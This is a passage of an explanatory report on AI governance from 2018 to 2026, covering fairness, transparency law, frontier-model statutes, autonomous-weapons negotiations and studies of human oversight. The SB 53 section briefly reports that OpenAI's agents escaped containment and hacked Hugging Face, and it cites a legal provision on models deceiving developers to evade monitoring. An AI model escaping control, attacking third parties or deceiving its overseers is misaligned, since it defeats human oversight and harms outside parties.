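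A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed on July 23, 2025. It directed federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gave "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of an ideology that distorts a model's answers, and objected to developers manipulating how models represent race or sex. A developer who adjusts a model so that its pictures of scientists include more women might be correcting a bias under the 2022 document but introducing one under the 2025 order.

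In December 2025 another order attacked state AI laws and singled out Colorado's, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false results to avoid a differential impact. Four months later, a Justice Department announcement accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The law firm Proskauer notes that the announcement repeated concerns from the order.

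These policies lead to different responses to the tool that selected 48 women and 60 men. Under the 2023 guidance, the employer should ask whether the tool is related to the job and whether another tool would work as well with a smaller gap. Under the 2025 orders, a federal agency should give the gap little attention unless someone intended it. An employer that closed the gap by selecting 12 more women because they were women would be doing what the Justice Department calls discrimination. Both policies oppose bias, and there is a serious argument for each. The 2023 approach is supported by the fact that a neutral-looking test can shut out people who could do the job, and the 2025 approach by the risk that a rule about group results can encourage employers to treat individuals by group.

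The first Trump administration joined the OECD Recommendation, which includes fairness and non-discrimination among its values, in 2019, and the Biden administration joined in revising it in 2024. The two administrations had incompatible views of disparate impact, but both could accept almost the same clause because it hid their disagreement by leaving the issue out. Americans had been arguing openly about disparate impact since the 1970s, however, and the change of policy in 2025 followed an election. A more explicit OECD clause would probably have lost the support of one administration without changing the views of either.

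### Bias in training data under the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act addresses bias mainly through requirements on data and sets no ratio. Providers of high-risk systems must train and test them on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must look for biases that are likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law already prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them. As adopted in 2024, the article also let providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they could not otherwise detect and correct bias. Without knowing people's ethnicity, a provider cannot compare results by ethnicity. But even accurate, representative data do not determine which results are fair. A tool trained on accurate records from an employer that promoted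 mostly men may favor men, and the provider still has to choose between measures of fairness that can conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so no authority has yet had to enforce an interpretation of "sufficiently representative". Goodwin presents the delay as a sign of concern about overregulation, which suggests that the cost of compliance has delayed Article 10 more than disagreement over what bias means.

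## Transparency in law and practice, 2018 to 2026

Demands for transparency differ, but most are compatible, whereas two measures of fairness can contradict each other. A rejected borrower, her bank, the bank's regulator and a journalist may all want transparency, but a document that satisfies one of them may be useless to the rest. Between 2018 and 2026, courts and legislatures turned several of these demands into fairly definite duties. Vague wording delayed one of them by years, but the conflicts that remain are mostly about what companies may keep secret.

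### Five demands on one credit score

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a scoring company adapts it to rate borrowers, and a bank relies on the scores when deciding on loans. The bank also uses a chatbot, built on the same model, to take applications and write refusal letters. Transparency could then mean at least five things, and EU law has a rule for each.

| Demand | Who receives it | What the makers hand over | EU rule |
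|---|---|---|---|
| A reason | The rejected applicant | Which of her data counted, and what would have changed the result | Data protection law, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 |
| Instructions | The bank | What the score predicts, how accurate it is, when it is unreliable and how staff should oversee it | AI Act, Article 13 |
| Documentation | The regulator | Design choices, training and test data, test results and risk controls | AI Act, Article 11 |
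| Public disclosure | Anyone | A summary of the content that the developer used to train the general-purpose model | AI Act, Article 53 |
| A label | People who use the chatbot or read its output | A notice that they are dealing with AI, and a machine-readable mark in the text it writes | AI Act, Article 50 |

No single company in this chain can meet all five demands, because the developer doesn't know about the applicant and the bank doesn't know what went into the model. Nor can one disclosure stand in for another. If the bank tells the applicant that it rejected her because of two late phone bills, she can dispute the bills, but the regulator learns nothing about how the tool treats thousands of other people. Test results for those people would help the regulator but wouldn't explain her rejection. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) similarly sorts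 older EU texts by audience. Official guidance on algorithmic auditing was addressed to designers, programmers and certifiers, while the right to know a decision's logic belonged to individuals.

The word "transparency" therefore has several distinct meanings. This ambiguity is easier to resolve than a dispute about fairness, because a legislature can require transparency in every one of those senses, as the EU more or less did.

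### The disputed right to an explanation

The applicant's demand has the longest legal history. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the regulation would effectively let people ask why an algorithm had decided as it did. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate the inputs to the prediction, so that someone could find out which features mattered most or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. They doubted that anyone could explain a large neural network this way.

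Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contained only a "right to be informed". They read "meaningful information about the logic involved" as a limited entitlement that did not include an explanation of a specific decision. On their reading, the bank might have to give the applicant a list of the factors that go into its scores, but would not have to tell her that her phone bills had led to her rejection. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought that the same phrase was a right to explanation, whatever it was called, and that the information had to be good enough for people to exercise their other rights.

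The GDPR's text supported both camps. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) compares its two lists of safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. The binding list, in Article 22, includes human review and the chance to express one's view and contest the decision. The non-binding preamble repeats these and adds an explanation, so the drafters had evidently considered including one in the binding list. They seem to have preserved a disagreement instead of settling it, although we can't tell from the two lists alone who wanted what.

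It was also unclear which decisions counted. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. New York City's hiring law has a similar gap.

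### A ten-euro phone contract

The court settled the larger dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined, saying the agency had already provided enough information. CK challenged that refusal in court.

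An expert for the second court wanted the agency to hand over CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the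 result.

Our imaginary bank could meet that suggestion by telling the applicant that her score of 540 fell short of the required 580, and that without the two late bills it would have been 590. The scoring company can work this out by changing one input and running the system again, even if nobody understands how the network works. This partly answers Goodman and Flaxman's worry about neural networks, but the applicant still doesn't learn whether two late bills *should* lower her score by 50 points.

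The judges also had to interpret "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in meaning across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch version uses a word for useful, the Romanian version uses a word for relevant, and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated these senses as complementary, so a company has to satisfy all of them. By contrast, no court had the authority to reconcile the differing English and French texts of the 1967 resolution on Israel.

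A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must now give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the company may withhold from the applicant. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally refused access whenever a secret was at stake.

The vague wording is to blame for much of this. Scholars argued over the right for nearly nine years after the EU adopted the GDPR, and the dispute over CK's phone contract went through two Austrian courts before it reached the CJEU. If the drafters had put "explanation" in the binding list, Dun & Bradstreet would have had a weaker case, though it could still have pleaded trade secrets. But the phrase did eventually gain a fairly definite meaning, because one court could interpret it for the whole EU.

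### Training data and labels under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions that the GDPR does not cover because a human took part. It applies when a person bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The company using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. The duties for credit scoring now apply from December 2027, so the bank and its regulator will wait longer for their documents.

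Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content since August 2025, though those with models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission made that phrase more specific in July 2025 by publishing a template. It asks developers to name the large public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the web domains they scraped most heavily, normally the top 10% by volume of content. Smaller companies may list fewer. A novelist could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a site full of pirated books, but not whether her own novel was among them. The word "transparency" doesn't specify how much developers must disclose, so the 10% figure is a compromise between helping copyright holders and protecting developers' trade secrets.

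The labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, and anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest, must generally label it visibly. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the only concession on timing gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. That deadline has passed, so the marking rule now covers both old and new systems.

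In the credit example, the chatbot has to identify itself as an AI, and its letters need the hidden mark. The letters don't need a visible label, because a private refusal of credit is not published text on a public matter.

Companies had little time to study the final guidelines, which the Commission published on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), national authorities will use the guidelines as their main reference when checking compliance, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In June, the Commission had also published a voluntary code on marking and labelling. The code has separate sections for companies that build generative systems and those that use them, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

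### What the transparency index measures

Public disclosure is the only one of the five demands with a regular scorecard. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team designed new indicators, had outsiders review them and contacted 23 companies. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports on six more. Each company could respond to its initial scores before the team finalised them.

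The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* takes its title from this trend, and seven of the nine companies scored in both editions did lose points. But the average for all nine fell only from 55 to 49. The headline figure fell mostly because some fairly open developers left the index and four secretive ones joined, including xAI and Midjourney with 14 points each. The indicators also changed between editions, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. Meta's and Mistral's losses are probably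 too large for the changed indicators alone to explain, but the evidence for an industry-wide collapse is weaker.

Stanford HAI concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, because the industry has no common incentive. However, the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine for transparency about the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. This may be because business customers can ask awkward questions before signing a contract, but four companies are too few to be sure.

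### Frontier developers in California and New York

California made some public disclosure compulsory for the most capable models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models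 it uses internally.

The law lets each company write its own danger thresholds and then requires the company to comply with them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the state verifies their claims, and lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the questions California still has to answer. That detail matters because the approach rewards vague promises. A company that promises to stop training at a measurable threshold can break the law by continuing, but it will be hard to prove a violation by one that promises "appropriate" measures.

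Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act into line with California's law from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that legislators copied the list of framework requirements and the definition of "catastrophic risk" directly from California's law.

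Some differences remained after the copying. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, while Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. The rules are still compatible, since a company could write one framework detailed enough for both states. In this case, a complaint about vagueness led legislators to adopt a more specific text that another state had already tried, and the rules converged. Illinois has also passed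 a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

Later in the year, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider this serious enough for SB 53's reporting duty. This is because, under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York copied, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which involves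 more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Most of these limits are precise, and they excluded an event that many people would have expected an AI safety law to cover. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

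The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also called OpenAI a public nuisance, a much older and vaguer legal concept than anything in SB 53. New York's law is not yet in force.

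### Secrets, security and privacy

When legislators specified what companies must disclose, companies could object to specific losses. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to reveal what is in their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that datasets are valuable because they are not public. Just over three months later, xAI attacked Colorado's act for being too vague. Both complaints may be sincere, but together they suggest that better drafting would not have satisfied xAI.

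SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The developer first decides what is secret, and a reader who sees only the redacted version can't easily challenge that decision. The CJEU's rule is stricter because a company that withholds part of an explanation has to show the withheld material to an authority or a court.

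Some of this secrecy has good reasons. Details of how a developer guards an unreleased model would help a thief, and a report on a dangerous capability may help competitors acquire it, which is why Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in an assessment by the evaluator METR in November 2026. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but must consider trade secrets and security. The public therefore depends on officials to notice patterns in the incidents. From 2028, New York officials must publish an annual summary of incidents, without naming the companies.

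Transparency can also conflict with other people's privacy. The expert in CK's case wanted other people's scores because CK could not otherwise test whether the agency had told her the truth, but those people had not agreed to show her their credit ratings. A court can examine the scores privately and tell CK whether the explanation is accurate, but she then has to trust the court.

### Whether anyone acts on what they learn

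Studies of people working with AI tools cast doubt on whether explanations improve their decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice any more closely. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A bank that gives its loan officers an explanation with every score may therefore find that they follow the scores more often without making better loans.

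These experiments tested the bank's position, not the applicant's. An applicant needs to spot errors, such as a late bill that was not hers, which doesn't require judging the whole model. A short explanation could plausibly help her spot them, but it would do little about discrimination, which usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants. *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) argued early on, on legal grounds rather than from measurements, that a right to an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for the harms people feared from algorithms.

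Public disclosure has had some visible effects, mainly on the companies doing the disclosing. When the index team asked developers for reports in 2024, the developers revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Disclosure can have little effect when nobody checks, as New York City's hiring audits showed. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came after OpenAI had released the model, so the group could use the company's published commitments to accuse it but not to prevent the release.

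## Human control in weapons talks and product law, 2013 to 2026

Human control appears in fewer AI guidelines than fairness or transparency, but governments have argued about its meaning for more than a decade, mostly in talks about weapons. By 2025 their diplomats had written a fairly specific draft of what it requires, and in 2026 the United States and Russia got some of those specifics removed. In civilian law, the EU's AI Act will give people the power to overrule a high-risk system, but experiments suggest that people often go along with a system when it is wrong.

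### What "meaningful human control" leaves open

In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The following year, governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The phrase soon became common in the talks.

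Like "human control", the phrase "meaningful human control" suited both campaigners and generals. The word "meaningful" ruled out a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but committed nobody to much else. Delegates could also use the phrase without first defining an autonomous weapon, which is still difficult. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, was still using "meaningful human control" in the title of a statement in November 2026 (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

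The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify which decision a person must control, who that person is, when they must act or what they must know. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. Suppose an officer sends one over a valley for two hours, with approval to attack any air-defence radar it finds there. It finds three and dives at the second. The officer chose the kind of target, the place and the time limit, and engineers chose what the software would recognise as a radar. Nobody chose that particular radar or knew that a family had taken shelter beside it ten minutes earlier. The officer probably had meaningful control if that requires a person to set sensible limits on a weapon they understand, but nobody had it if it requires a person to judge each attack.

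### One munition under three official texts

Three official texts lead to much the same result for this munition, despite their different wording.

| Text | Test | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | "Human-machine interaction", at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use is lawful | Acceptable if the officer can use it lawfully, since her approval before launch counts as interaction |
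| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | An autonomous weapon, which the department may use after testing and, normally, a review by senior officials |
| China's working paper for the CCW (2022) | A weapon is unacceptable if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond human expectations | Acceptable if the officer can call it off |

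In 2019, the CCW members used the word "interaction" instead of "control", except when they mentioned the chain of command. "Interaction" is a much looser word, because it also covers an engineer who tests a weapon years before a battle.

The US directive draws a clearer distinction. The munition counts as autonomous because the officer approved a class of targets and let the machine choose among them. If she had picked the radar herself, it would be semi-autonomous and would not normally need the senior review. But the directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate". American officials told the CCW in 2018 that the word was flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every situation.

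China's definition is narrow because a weapon seems to need all five features to meet it. Such a weapon would be of little use to any army, since its owner could neither aim it nor call it off. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up anything it was likely to want. The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, so a munition that attacked only radars but could not be recalled would fit neither category.

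All three texts would let the officer launch a munition that she can recall, but a strict reading of Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks would not. The governments had published these positions, so the diplomats who used the loose phrase "human control" almost certainly knew about the disagreement.

### How the negotiating text gained detail and lost it

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters. It therefore includes the radar-hunting munition.

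The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase seems to combine the Americans' "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and to add "context-appropriate" for governments that wanted flexibility. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), although 42 states were ready to start negotiating a treaty. A United Nations transcript shows that one delegate preferred "human involvement" but accepted the chair's wording.

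The measures under that heading are more concrete. A person must assess the legal obligations, especially those raised by how the weapon picks and attacks its targets. Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and it must allow timely deactivation, destroy or disable itself, or both. Our officer would have to cap the number of attacks and make sure the munition could not leave the valley, but she still would not have to approve the particular radar.

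Even the position of the phrase mattered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved it from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, which suggests that human control is a new obligation. The chair described the underlying dispute to reporters in March 2026. According to ThePrint, some governments wanted new rules because the laws of war place duties on states and individuals but not on machines, while others thought existing law was enough.

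An early draft required states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for them. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the chair had deleted this language. By August a similar requirement was back, and in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep it.

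On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards, the *Washington Post* reported. One was a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, citing the same report, says the diplomats also deleted the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a reference to ethical considerations. They made these changes in a closed session. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The clause on reviewing targets mattered most for our munition, because it might have required the officer to look at the radar before the strike.

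The August draft had already dropped another limit from earlier versions, which restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC wanted the limit restored because other objects can change status quickly. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a munition reaches it.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement", and statements from that evening suggest that it partly was. In a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the definition still covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class. He contrasted this with a weapon sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves.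 Turkey's delegate then said that the references to control and judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. He gave this reading before the group adopted the text, so the other delegations had notice of it. Panama's delegate, by contrast, had called the human-control paragraphs the heart of the discussion, according to another United Nations transcript.

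Loose wording explains little of this dispute, because the United States and Russia objected to clauses whose meaning was fairly plain. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quotes a senior diplomat who said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States preferred something closer to guidelines, arguing that existing law already governs warfare. Xinhua reports that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Defense Department's 2023 directive, and that in June President Trump ordered the department to update that directive within 90 days. The department had not published a new version by late September.

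Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the weakened report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference was to make the next decision in November. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject that month. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

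Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night in Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The proposed "protocol" became an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding terms and would be presumed to take the form of a protocol, and then the presumption disappeared. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text called on states to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

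The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write this instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text.

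The word "elaborate" is a clear case of strategic ambiguity, since treaty supporters can read it as drafting and Russia can read it as only discussion. The ambiguity at least kept everyone in the talks. The ozone negotiators in Vienna also postponed their hardest question, but new science and the prospect of substitutes soon made it easier to settle. It is hard to see what would make agreement easier for governments that expect autonomous weapons to give them an advantage in war.

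### A declaration without the United States and China

On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed the non-binding joint declaration, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both had endorsed a looser call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023.

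The reasons China and the United States stayed out are less well documented than the fact that they did. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, its delegate called on countries to ensure that the relevant weapons "always remain under human control" and to support the UN "in playing its due role". The account does not explain why China stayed out. Geopolitechs relays explanations from Jin Liang, a reporter at *Beijing Daily*. Jin wrote that China had doubts about the vague wording of principles such as "responsible use", feared rules that would preserve other countries' lead, and wanted room to develop its own systems while it caught up. Jin thought the Americans wanted to protect their lead and did not want to write rules together with China.

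This is weak evidence about American motives, because it comes from a newspaper in a rival state. It is somewhat better evidence about Chinese thinking, though not an official statement. China's complaint about vagueness is less convincing because its own proposals for "human-centred" military AI are no clearer than "responsible use". Jin's other point seems more plausible. Outsiders can hardly check what software a weapon runs, so each government worries that it would keep the rules while its rival cheated. The two countries had found it easier to agree on a narrower point. In 2024 their presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

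### A dispute over the word "lawful"

Contracts can also define what human control means. In early 2026 the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the wording of a contract. According to GPD's *The AI Governance Void* (2026), the department wanted to use the models for "every lawful purpose in defence". Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then announced that it was cutting ties with the company and designated it a national security risk.

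The word "lawful" adds nothing to existing law, though it sounds firmer than "meaningful" or "appropriate". No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department's directive allows them. The radar-hunting munition in our example could be lawful and still be the kind of weapon Anthropic had in mind. GPD, a civil society group, presents the dispute as being about whether companies can take a position on "what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The two sides understood each other's terms well enough but disagreed about who should set the limits.

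OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. The extract it published allows all lawful purposes, but bars using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A change in policy could therefore narrow the ban. OpenAI replied that the contract held the department to its policies as they stood at the time. That claim became more important in June, when Trump ordered the directive's revision. Within days of the deal, the parties also added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in February as well.

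Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling depended on what human control means.

### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, but it contains the most detailed civilian rule on human control. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider has to make it possible for them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

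- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

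This answers several of the questions that "meaningful human control" leaves open. A bank must choose an overseer who can reverse a particular refusal and who knows where the credit score is unreliable. But nearly everything on the list concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a bank whose loan officers understood the score and had an override button would satisfy most of it even if they approved every wrong refusal. Article 14 also gives inspectors no error rate or other measure for deciding that oversight was not "effective". For most listed uses, companies have until December 2027 to work out what effective oversight means.

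### Whether people can do the job

In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not do what these policies expected of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because a government could defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who had the final say. The evidence on how well people oversee algorithms is now fairly old, and much of it concerns simpler software, but later experiments have mostly supported Green's conclusion.

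Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested human oversight of AI in hiring in 2025. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with and without help from a simulated AI tool. Without the tool, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the tool favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Those who first took a test of their unconscious associations were only 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes.

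The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's suggestions available. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73% on the diagnostic score, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small, but it is directly relevant to the AI Act, which relies heavily on overseers who are competent and aware of automation bias.

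Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three larger experiments in January 2026, with 1,372 participants in all. People solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly varied its accuracy. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing made them reject more of the bad advice, but many still followed it.

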